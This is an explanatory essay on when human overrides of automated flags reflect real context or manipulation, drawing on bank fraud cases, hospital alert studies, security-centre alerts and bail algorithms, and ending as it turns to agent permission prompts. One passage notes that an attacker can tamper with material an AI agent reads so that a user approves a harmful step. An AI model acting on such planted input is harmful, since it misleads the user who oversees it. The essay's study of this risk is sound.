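# When a human override of an AI flag reflects context and when it reflects manipulation

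## What is an override of an AI flag, and why can the same click mean opposite things?

Computer systems now screen many human actions for signs of harm. Banks check payments for fraud, hospital software compares prescriptions with the patient's record, and security tools search network traffic for intruders. Some of these systems follow hand-written rules and others use machine learning, but most leave some decisions to a person. A flag is a system's warning that an action or event is probably harmful, whether or not the system also blocks it. An override is a person's decision to dismiss a flag or proceed despite it.

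Suppose two customers each try to send £21,000 to an account they have never paid before. Their bank's fraud system holds both transfers and asks for confirmation. One customer has hired a builder she knows, so she confirms. The other is on the phone with a man who says he works for the bank and has told her to say the money is for a builder. She confirms too. The bank records the same amount, stated purpose and click for both customers.

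*Impersonation unmasked*, published by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, describes a real case. Betty, aged 84, tried to make a first payment of £21,000 for building work on behalf of her grandson. Her bank found the payment suspicious, and its fraud team contacted her. Their conversation revealed that the builder was a scammer and that someone claiming to represent the bank had asked her to help stop a fraud inside it. The bank prevented a total loss of £42,000. If it had only asked her to click a confirmation button, it would have recorded a payment to a builder.

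### Wrong flags and harmless ones

People who work with alarms tend to call any flag that uncovers no real problem a false positive. In the strict sense, a false positive is a detector's mistake, where the system wrongly classes harmless activity as an attack. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that review an organisation's security alerts. One analyst put the share of false positives at 99%, but on closer questioning, most of these turned out to be what another analyst called benign triggers, flags that correctly matched their rule but had a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java may flag one that the company keeps because an old system needs it.

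A better detector reduces false positives but does much less to reduce benign triggers, because the information it lacks is about the organisation's own affairs. The two can be hard to tell apart. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a retailer that sold furniture called a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that deletes a table, so every sale triggered the alarm for a database attack, and the analysts could not simply switch the rule off.

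*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, sorts 14.4 million network alerts recorded at an American supercomputing centre from December 2020 to July 2022. Benign triggers made up 49% and failed attack attempts 27%, while successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. About 2.7 million of the alerts came from outside firms helping the centre test its defences. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and never documented. No detector could have inferred that context, and most of the humans did not have it either. This was one research network, unusually open to outsiders, and a bank's mix of alerts would differ.

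### Why most flags for rare events are false

The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful. When it is very low, even an accurate detector's flags are mostly wrong. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000. Payment fraud has about the same base rate, affecting roughly 1 in 10,000 transactions, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026).

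Suppose 100 out of a million payments are fraudulent, and a detector flags 99% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments.

- Flags on fraudulent payments: 99% of 100 = 99
- Flags on honest payments: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of flags that are right: 99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

Bayes' theorem gives the same result in general form:

P(fraud | flag) = P(fraud) × P(flag | fraud) / [P(fraud) × P(flag | fraud) + P(honest) × P(flag | honest)]

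Most flags are wrong because honest payments far outnumber fraudulent ones. Catching every fraud would add only one correct flag, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half the flags correct. In Axelsson's example of a small computer network, 2 records in 100,000 came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true.

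The 1% false-alarm rate here is an assumption, and a bank can tune its own system to flag far fewer honest payments if it accepts missing more frauds. If every customer whom this detector flagged pressed "confirm" without reading the warning, 99% of those overrides would be correct, so an excellent record of overriding flags does not prove that a person has good judgement.

### The kinds of override

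An informed override is based on true and relevant facts that the system did not have. For example, software may flag a prescription because the patient's record lists an allergy to the drug, and the doctor may override the flag because they know the patient has since taken the drug without trouble. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses recorded evidence of this kind to identify false alerts.

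A habitual override is a reflex, made without examining the flag. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied a reminder about urinary catheters that had stayed in too long. They treated a dismissal within one second as probably automatic, since a doctor was unlikely to have taken in the text in that time. A habitual override can still be the right decision, and expert reviews of overrides usually don't measure habit. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, asked whether each alert suited the patient and whether the doctor's response did. By that test, dismissing a useless alert without thinking counts as a justifiable override.

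An override can also be an honest error, with no attacker involved. For example, a doctor might consider the warning rather than dismiss it by reflex, but rely on last week's kidney test and get the dose wrong. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* notes that overrides are often justified, but can lead to serious harm, including death, when a clinician inadvertently ignores important information.

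An induced override is one that an attacker brought about, which can happen in two different ways. One is to influence the person's judgement. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Scammers told Parminder to move money from his bank account* gives an illustrative case. A caller tells Parminder that odd payments are leaving his account. Parminder logs in, sees nothing unusual and asks for proof, and the caller points him to a text message that seems to provide it. He then starts moving his money to a "safe account". A message warns him that fraudsters impersonate other people, but he clicks the green "Continue" button next to it. The bank showed this message on every payment, so it was not strictly a flag, but clicking past it had the same effect as overriding one. Attackers often also coach the person step by step, commonly by phone, including on what to answer when a warning appears.

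An attacker can also leave the person's judgement alone and falsify the facts they rely on. *Fraudsters use an email intercept to trick complainants into sending money*, a case from the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman (CIFO), describes Mr and Mrs D, who had just paid their builder for finished work. The next day, a criminal who had broken into the builder's email account used it to request about £2,000 more, payable to a new bank account. They paid it, and the criminal took the money. Their bank raised no flag. If it had, the couple would have reasoned soundly and confirmed in good faith that they were paying their builder.

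In CIFO's *Ombudsman Decision* of March 2026, a bank flagged Ms T's £1,075 rental deposit as high risk, held the payment and spoke to her the next day. She explained what the money was for and said that she had received the account details directly from the landlord and had a copy of the landlord's passport. The bank warned her that she would not be able to get the money back if the payment was a scam. She went ahead, and the "landlord" turned out to be an impostor. Nothing in the transcript suggests that she lied or that anyone had told her what to say.

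The two methods are often mixed, as the text message to Parminder shows, and industry statistics do not separate them. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts 248,070 cases in 2025 of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks a person into authorising a transfer. It divides them into "malicious payee" scams, such as fake sellers and fake investments, and "malicious redirection", with about 27,000 cases. But redirection includes both the hacked builder's invoice and the fake call from the bank. The categories are based on where the money was meant to go, so they reveal little about what went wrong in the victim's reasoning.

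### The stolen account

None of these kinds covers a criminal who logs in as the customer, because any confirmation then comes from the thief. UK Finance counts such transfers separately, as unauthorised fraud. The distinction matters because the usual defence against a stolen account is a stricter identity check, which a manipulated customer passes because she is the real account holder. Manipulation of the payer made up 67% of credit-transfer fraud in Ireland in 2025, according to the Central Bank of Ireland.

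English law makes the same distinction. According to the UK Supreme Court's case summary, a fraudster posing as a financial regulator's employee deceived Mrs Philipp, a Barclays customer, into transferring £700,000. The court held in 2023 that, because she gave the instruction herself, the bank had no general common-law duty to stop it, as Maitland Chambers' *The Supreme Court hand down a landmark judgment* explains. Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to reimburse many such victims, even though the victims authorised the payments themselves.

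Some cases fall on both sides of the line. In CIFO's *Multiple unauthorised payments following an impersonation scam*, a scammer posing as Sarah's bank rang her work colleague, who passed on a number for her to call back. When she rang it, the person who answered persuaded her to install software and share security codes. Sarah was tricked into allowing remote access, but the fraudster used it to take £24,000. Firms have told Open Banking (2026), the body behind Britain's standard for payments through third-party apps, that newer scams increasingly blur the boundary.

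### How flags and overrides work in five settings

In hospitals, flags come from clinical decision support, software that warns clinicians about their orders. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) defines an alert as a message that software generates from a rule, an order, a documentation event or a predictive model, and distinguishes it from a bedside monitor alarm. An active alert interrupts the doctor and requires a click or a reason. A passive alert appears beside the order, so a doctor can override it by doing nothing, which makes overrides harder to count. Park and colleagues found that many doctors withdrew a flagged prescription and later issued it again, and the researchers counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override. Nobody in these studies is trying to deceive the doctor, so they provide good evidence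 on knowledge and habit but poor evidence on manipulation.

A SOC analyst, by contrast, usually reviews events that someone else caused. Tools raise alerts, software combines them into alarms, and the analyst uses logs and knowledge of the organisation to decide whether each alarm is real. The analyst overrides an alarm by closing it as harmless. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on coworkers to tell them about changes. One team investigated a surge of unusual traffic that the network engineers at the next desks could not explain either, because someone had installed a new security tool without telling them.

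With payments, the customer who wants the transaction to go through is also the one who overrides the flag. The bank may show a warning on screen or hold the money until the customer answers questions. Similarly, a phone owner who sees a warning that an app looks harmful or comes from an unknown source can tap through it to install the app.

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. Many agents ask their user's permission before certain actions. An agent may ask about every action of a given type without judging the particular one dangerous, so a permission prompt is not always a flag. But approving a dangerous action has the same effect as overriding a flag, because the action goes ahead when a person allows it. The user often relies on the agent's description of what it is about to do. If an attacker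 has tampered with the material the agent was reading, the user may approve a harmful step for reasons that look sound, much as Mr and Mrs D did.

### The problem for the system

A system that ignores overrides loses information it can't get any other way. In the worked example, a bank that disregarded every confirmation would refuse 9,999 honest payments to stop 99 fraudulent ones. A security operations center that ignored overrides would keep treating the testers it hired as intruders.

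Accepting every override is no better. The flag would still stop a thief's transfer when the real customer disowns it, but it would offer little protection against anyone able to phone, text or email that customer. Such an attacker only needs to get the customer to override the flag, which is no harder when the detector improves.

The system therefore has to decide how much weight to give an override without knowing whether it reflects context or manipulation, and asking more questions does not reliably reveal which. Ms T's bank held her payment, spoke to her, asked where the account details had come from and warned her about the risk. The ombudsman concluded that the bank could not reasonably have done more. Her first complaint, before she discovered the fraud, was about the delay.

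## How often do people have good reason to overrule a flag?

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and clinics, whose records show the flag, the doctor's response and much of what happened to the patient. Researchers usually report the override rate, which is the share of flags that people overrule, and the appropriateness rate, which is the share of those overrides that expert reviewers later judge justified.

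*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of software that warns doctors about their prescriptions. Across the studies, doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of the warnings, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

### Allergy alerts and kidney alerts

Part of the spread comes from the type of alert. Poly and colleagues report that 63.4% to 100% of overrides were appropriate for drug-allergy alerts, compared with 27% to 87.5% for alerts that a drug or dose is unsuitable for a patient with weak kidneys. In one outpatient study they included, reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney overrides, which is below the range in the review's summary.

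A plausible explanation is that doctors often know more than the software about a recorded allergy because they can ask the patient, whereas a kidney alert relies on a blood test, and talking to the patient adds little to the result. But the type of alert can't explain everything, because in two intensive care studies, 27% and 87.5% of kidney alert overrides were judged appropriate.

Two studies covering the same 36 primary care practices in Boston from 2009 to 2011 show the contrast in more detail. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined alerts about dangerous drug interactions. The practices had already removed unimportant alerts, but prescribers still overrode 60% of those that remained. The researchers sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate. The other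 158 included drug combinations that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, an abnormal heart rhythm or a dangerous excess of serotonin.

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied the kidney alerts in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. Prescribers overrode 78% of the alerts. The researchers reviewed 289 overrides and found that only 85 (29%) were appropriate. In most of those 85 cases, the patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily or was close to the alert threshold. Overrides were appropriate much more often when the doctor was renewing a prescription (72 of 201) than starting a new one (2 of 43).

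### How reviewers decide, and what hindsight does

The two Boston figures are not fully comparable because the reviewers applied different tests. Cho and colleagues read each patient's chart, checking first whether kidney function had been poor for the past six months or had only dipped, then whether the record supported the prescriber's reason for overriding, and finally whether the prescriber had tried a substitute or adjusted the treatment. Slight and colleagues started with a panel's list of drug combinations it considered too dangerous, and counted overrides involving those as inappropriate. The 68% comes largely from this sorting. When the researchers then read the charts for the 338 overrides counted as appropriate, they found that the prescriber had carried out the intended action, such as a follow-up test, in only 214.

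The share of overrides judged appropriate can depend heavily on the test reviewers use. The outpatient study whose reviewers judged 12% of kidney overrides appropriate covered the same three years and reported a 60% override rate for drug-interaction alerts. Its reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate, compared with 68% in the study by Slight and colleagues.

Reviewers usually agree with one another. The studies in Poly and colleagues' review that reported kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, had values between 0.79 and 0.97. This shows that the reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but they could agree just as closely if they shared bad criteria.

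Hindsight can also distort a reviewer's judgment, because the chart includes entries made after the prescription. A later blood test can make an override look wise or reckless, although the doctor didn't know the result when they clicked. The reviewer also lacks some information that the doctor had. Cho and colleagues sometimes struggled to find evidence in the chart to support a prescriber's statement that a patient had tolerated a drug. The prescriber may have been wrong, or the patient may have told them so and nobody wrote it down. Chart review will tend to count an informed override as a bad one when the information never reached the record, which is a problem because the question is what people know that the system doesn't.

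### An emergency department where most alerts were irrelevant

Park and colleagues reviewed 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department, judging each alert separately from the doctor's response to it. They judged only 28 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant to the patient, and the doctor's response appropriate in 353 cases (92.4%).

The 7.3% applies only to 20 medication alerts, not to the department's alerts in general. The researchers chose alerts that doctors frequently overrode because they expected these to be less relevant, and they left out drug interactions. Their reviewers also agreed with each other much less than reviewers in the other studies did, with a kappa of 0.47 on whether the alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the response was appropriate.

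The doctors' 92.4% score isn't strong evidence of good judgement, because it mostly reflects how many of the alerts were irrelevant. Doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts, but they also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant ones. If overriding an irrelevant alert always counts as correct, a doctor who overrode every alert unread would have been right 354 times out of 382, one more than the real doctors were. When an alert was relevant, the doctors were right about half the time, though 28 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

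### Alerts in security operations centres

Security analysts face the same problem on a larger scale. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, network monitoring produced an average of 134,000 alerts a day between 2018 and 2020. After the centre began to block some suspicious addresses automatically, the average fell to about 24,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022. The blocking dealt with 45% of those alerts, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

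The share of benign triggers among the later alerts, 49%, is probably an underestimate. The researchers went through the alerts with two of the centre's analysts and counted an alert as benign only if there was clear evidence of a legitimate explanation. For example, 1.4 million alerts came from websites that the centre hosted for its partners. Each site had an outside name but an internal address, a pattern that can also indicate a compromised machine.

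The 1,114 alerts that belonged to successful attacks, 0.01% of the total, came from three incidents, and one break-in to a database server in November 2021 caused 1,101 of them. An analyst who closed every alert unread would, as far as anyone knows, have been right almost every time, but would have dismissed the evidence of all three attacks.

Yang and colleagues classified the alerts but not the analysts' decisions about them. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied a small sample of such decisions in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. They built an AI assistant for a large university's SOC. For each alert, the assistant searches the logs and drafts a report with a verdict, and the analyst then decides how to close the ticket. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026, and their verdict matched the assistant's on 72.

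The assistant and the analyst disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the assistant called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the AI. A computer had contacted a harmless website that reports a visitor's internet address, which some password-stealing malware also does. The alert mentioned one such program as background, and the assistant reported it as though it were on the computer. The other six were judgement calls. Five depended on how much a clean reputation for the sender's address should count against a signature that matched malicious traffic. In four of those five, the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

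The clearest case of analysts knowing something the assistant didn't came from the 40 tickets it called uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Each tunnel looked odd in isolation, but the analysts knew that students at the university routinely set them up, and none of the assistant's tools recorded this.

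That information is true and relevant, but it concerns tunnels in general, not the one in the ticket. An analyst relying on it would probably also close the ticket on a tunnel that an intruder had set up. The study cannot show whether this happened, because nobody independently checked the analysts' verdicts. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant and read its draft before deciding.

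### Testing whether people know something the algorithm does not

Researchers can also compare decisions with outcomes instead of asking reviewers for their opinion. Checking only whether the person or the algorithm is right more often can mislead, because a person can be less accurate overall and still know something the algorithm doesn't. For example, a doctor may weigh blood pressure and pulse worse than a formula does, but learn something crucial by talking to the patient that no formula could extract from those measurements.

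Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for such information. Call the data available to the algorithm X, the person's decision Ŷ and the eventual outcome Y. If the person adds nothing, then among cases with the same X, the decision tells us nothing further about the outcome. In statistical notation, this hypothesis is

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that Y and Ŷ are independent once X is known. The test tries to reject it as follows.

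1. Pair up cases that look the same to the algorithm, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. Count the errors in the decisions that people actually made.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two decisions, so that each case receives the decision meant for the other. Count the errors again. Repeat the whole exercise many times, for example 1,000.
4. Find the share of these shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the real one, breaking ties at random. This share is, in effect, the p-value, the probability of doing so well by luck.

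If people used only X and some random noise, swapping their decisions would make no difference on average. If the real decisions do better than nearly all the shuffled ones, people must have been telling apart cases that the algorithm cannot.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates risk from nine facts about the patient. For the test, each decision to admit counted as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return to hospital after being sent home.

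The doctors' decisions were right for 55% of patients. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right for 60% and caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%. Even so, the test found strong evidence that the doctors knew something relevant that the score leaves out. In most of the 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, the swap changed nothing, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had fared alike. In 42 of the 44 pairs where it mattered, the doctors had admitted the patient who did badly and sent the other home. In the other two they had done the reverse. Guessing would have produced about 22 of each.

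The same method could test overrides, with X as all the flagging system's inputs, Ŷ as the decision to override or comply, and Y as whether the event proved harmful. Close pairs become hard to find when the system uses hundreds of inputs. The decision also must not change the outcome, but admitting a patient to hospital may do so because the patient is then treated. The result describes a group of decisions, so it cannot show which doctors had the extra information or whether any one decision used it.

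### Information that does not change the right action

Knowing something extra is not always a good enough reason to overrule a flag. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that tests like this one measure the wrong thing, because a person's knowledge can improve a prediction without changing what should be done about it. They propose measuring what they call boundary regret, which is the loss from sticking to the algorithm's choice after hearing from the person:

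boundary regret = value of the best action, given what the person adds − value of the algorithm's original action, given the same information

They prove that the average of this quantity equals the value of consulting the person at all.

Suppose a bank loses £1,000 when it lets a fraudulent payment through and £50 in goodwill when it refuses an honest one. Refusing is then cheaper whenever the chance of fraud is above 50 / 1,050, or about 4.8%. If a customer's explanation cuts the chance from 40% to 20%, the bank has learned a lot but should still refuse, so the boundary regret is zero. If the explanation cuts the chance from 8% to 2%, refusing would cost an average of £49 (98% of £50) and allowing the payment would cost £20 (2% of £1,000). The bank should now allow it, and the boundary regret is the difference, £29.

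Shah and colleagues studied 500 chest X-rays using an image classifier and five radiologists, who each read for five conditions. The radiologists' opinions substantially improved the predictions. But when the researchers weighted false alarms so heavily that acting was worthwhile only above a probability of 5/6, the same opinions had no estimated effect on the best action for 18 of the 25 combinations of reader and condition. A person needs stronger reasons to override when a mistake would do more harm.

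### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a natural experiment. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, the tool labels the call a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

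For a time, a fault turned some of the tool's inputs into zeros, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the correct scores. Its data covered 27,575 records of children, from 11,802 calls before and after the tool's introduction. Calls with the same displayed score could have different correct scores, so the researchers could see whether staff noticed the difference.

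Staff often had good reason to overrule the tool. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They were also somewhat better than chance at spotting false alarms. They overrode 43% of the calls that the tool labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all the calls it labelled mandatory.

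The correct score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that staff were right. But the results of their investigations also suggest that they were. When staff investigated a call with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the family later received services in more than half of the cases where the displayed score was too low, and in 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the facts was an important reason for this. The staff had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's database, where the figures were still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The study was retrospective and could not test these explanations separately. If De-Arteaga and colleagues are right, the protection came from information that the fault had not affected, and staff who saw only the score would have lacked it.

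### Judges who overrule a risk score

The evidence on bail judges is much less favorable to human overrides. In a large mid-Atlantic US city, an algorithm estimates whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges, who can overrule the algorithm, should do so.

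A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, without being any better at predicting who is dangerous. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they considered the 70% whom the algorithm rated safest, and calculated

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released

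A positive number means that the judge's overrides made things worse.

Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Banks have the same problem with payments they refuse. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from how misconduct varied between stricter and more lenient judges. Without those estimates, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

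In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random choices. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, so some people did have good reason to overrule it.

The two groups seem to have differed in their use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more successful judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. These findings are only suggestive. The main comparison also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law there requires,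 although the results held up when the researchers varied the definition of misconduct.

### What an override rate leaves out

The successful and unsuccessful judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have distinguished the two groups. The same was roughly true of the Boston kidney alerts. The prescribers who overrode most often did so 95% of the time and the rest 79% of the time, yet Cho and colleagues judged similar shares of their overrides appropriate (28.4% and 31.6%, respectively).

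Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to what people know. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed. A high override rate on its own may mean that the flags are poor, that the people reviewing them are well informed, or that they have stopped reading them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some measure of how the flagged events turned out.

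None of these studies included an attacker trying to manipulate the person who made the decision. The hackers in the SOC data were attacking the network, and nobody reported that they had tried to persuade an analyst to close an alert. Defendants and hotline callers may well distort the truth, but the researchers did not measure whether they did. The doctors in the bleeding study could learn from their patients because the patients had every reason to be honest. A fraudster who calls a bank customer also gives the customer information that the bank's software lacks, but that information is false.

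## How does alert fatigue turn overrides into habit, and how do attackers use it?

Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to each flag as the number of flags, most of them unimportant, grows. It can come from habituation, in which the brain responds less to a stimulus the more often it encounters it. It can also come from rational neglect, in which a person sensibly stops checking flags because nearly all of them are false and checking isn't worth the effort. Either way, the person clicks through flags without examining them. Redesigning the warning may counter habituation, but it doesn't give people a better reason to read flags that are almost always wrong.

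### How people stop noticing a warning

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured habituation. They scanned the brains of 15 people for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed in with ordinary software screens, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between showings, for example by turning red or jiggling.

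Activity in the brain's visual areas fell with each repetition of a warning. People's eyes also settled on fewer points, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. For the warnings that changed, attention faded more slowly.

People who look less closely may still decide well, so the researchers ran a second experiment on people's own phones. They built an Android app store, told students it belonged to someone else, and asked them to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on this list. The 102 students in the analysis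 saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and over a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, that rate had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same warning design and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing.

The 21-point gap between the groups is better evidence of habituation than the overall decline is. Some students may have learned that the warnings didn't matter, because none of the apps did any harm. But the apps were equally harmless for both groups, and a new colour or animation provides no information about danger. Changing the design slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

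Alarming content doesn't seem to stop people from getting used to a warning either. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each. Some brain regions responded more strongly to the warnings, including one that earlier research links to the anticipation of bad events. But with repetition, the response in those regions faded about as much for warnings as for ordinary screens. Participants only had to say whether each image was common in their experience, so the experiment did not test whether they would obey the warnings.

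### When ignoring flags makes sense

Rational neglect requires no loss of attention, only a comparison of costs. Examining a flag is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

where p is the share of flags that are right, d is the chance that a careful look at a right flag reveals the danger, L is the loss this would prevent and c is the cost of looking.

Suppose checking a flag takes 30 seconds of an employee's time, worth 25p, and reveals half of all attacks, each of which would cost £1,000. Checking breaks even if 1 flag in 2,000 is right. If 1 in 200 is right, each check saves £2.50 on average and is well worth the time. If 1 in 5,000 is right, each check saves only 10p on average, and the employee does better to click through.

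Whether a flag is worth reading also depends on whose loss you count. If an attack would cost the employer £1 million, the employer would want someone to read even the flags that are right once in 5,000 times. The employee who would have to read them bears little of that loss and may still have no reason to spend the time.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* suggests that, rather than calculating any of this, people may drift towards what psychologists call probability matching, responding to an alarm about as often as such alarms turn out to be right. This is a poor strategy for catching rare events. Someone who examined 1% of flags because 1% were right, without knowing which, would catch at most about 1% of the attacks.

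The same study compared two explanations of alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The records covered about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. One explanation was desensitisation, which is essentially habituation. The other was overload from complex work and uninformative alerts, which is close to rational neglect but also includes being too stretched to sort good alerts from bad.

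Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders a visit accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the rest. The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference, so clinicians weren't ignoring reminders just because they were busy.

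To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians were growing used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only a flu vaccination reminder showed this pattern, probably because patients who came later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. This favours overload over desensitisation as the explanation. However, six reminders are few, and the paper cites an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The researchers compared clinicians rather than varying the number of reminders, so the 30% figure does not prove that an extra reminder lowers acceptance.

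When the same alert repeats for the same patient, each override is not an independent judgement and counting it as one is misleading. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its later repeats for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it the first time. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Clinicians may have overridden the repeats out of habit, or their original reason may still have applied.

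Timing can also make a useful alert worthless. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Most of the New York reminders appeared at that moment. Neglect can also become permanent. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of wearable monitors, describes cases in which staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses.

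### Habits carry over to warnings people have never seen

People can override a flag out of habit the first time they see it. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, had 600 people sort pictures of Batman online into photographs and cartoons under time pressure. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" to dismiss a routine message reporting their score. A simulated security warning, apparently triggered by a website, replaced that message after the first picture for some participants, before they had seen any routine messages, and after the fifteenth for others, who had already dismissed 14.

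The effect depended on how much the warning looked like the routine message. For the most similar warning, a request for permission, the odds of clicking through were 2.6 times as high after 14 routine messages. In the researchers' model, the share of people who clicked through rose from about 25% to 46%. The increase was smaller for a request to install a browser extension, which looked somewhat less similar, and the evidence for it was weaker. There was no significant change for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

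To check whether people were just tired, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning. These participants dismissed the duck no faster after 14 messages than at the start, which suggests that tiredness was not the cause. Participants may still have become absorbed in the task, and they saw messages more often than people normally would.

*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports three more experiments, two in the field and one with brain scans. Habituation again spread from ordinary notifications to security warnings, but it spread less when the warnings looked different or required a different response. The authors argue that this spread can happen even when a person consciously knows the difference between a warning and a notification. A bank that rarely warns its customers therefore can't assume that they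 will read its warnings, because other software may already have trained them to click.

### An experiment on permission prompts

AI agents also cause alert fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve individual actions while the agent worked. One programming task can trigger dozens of these prompts, one for each file the agent changes and each command it runs.

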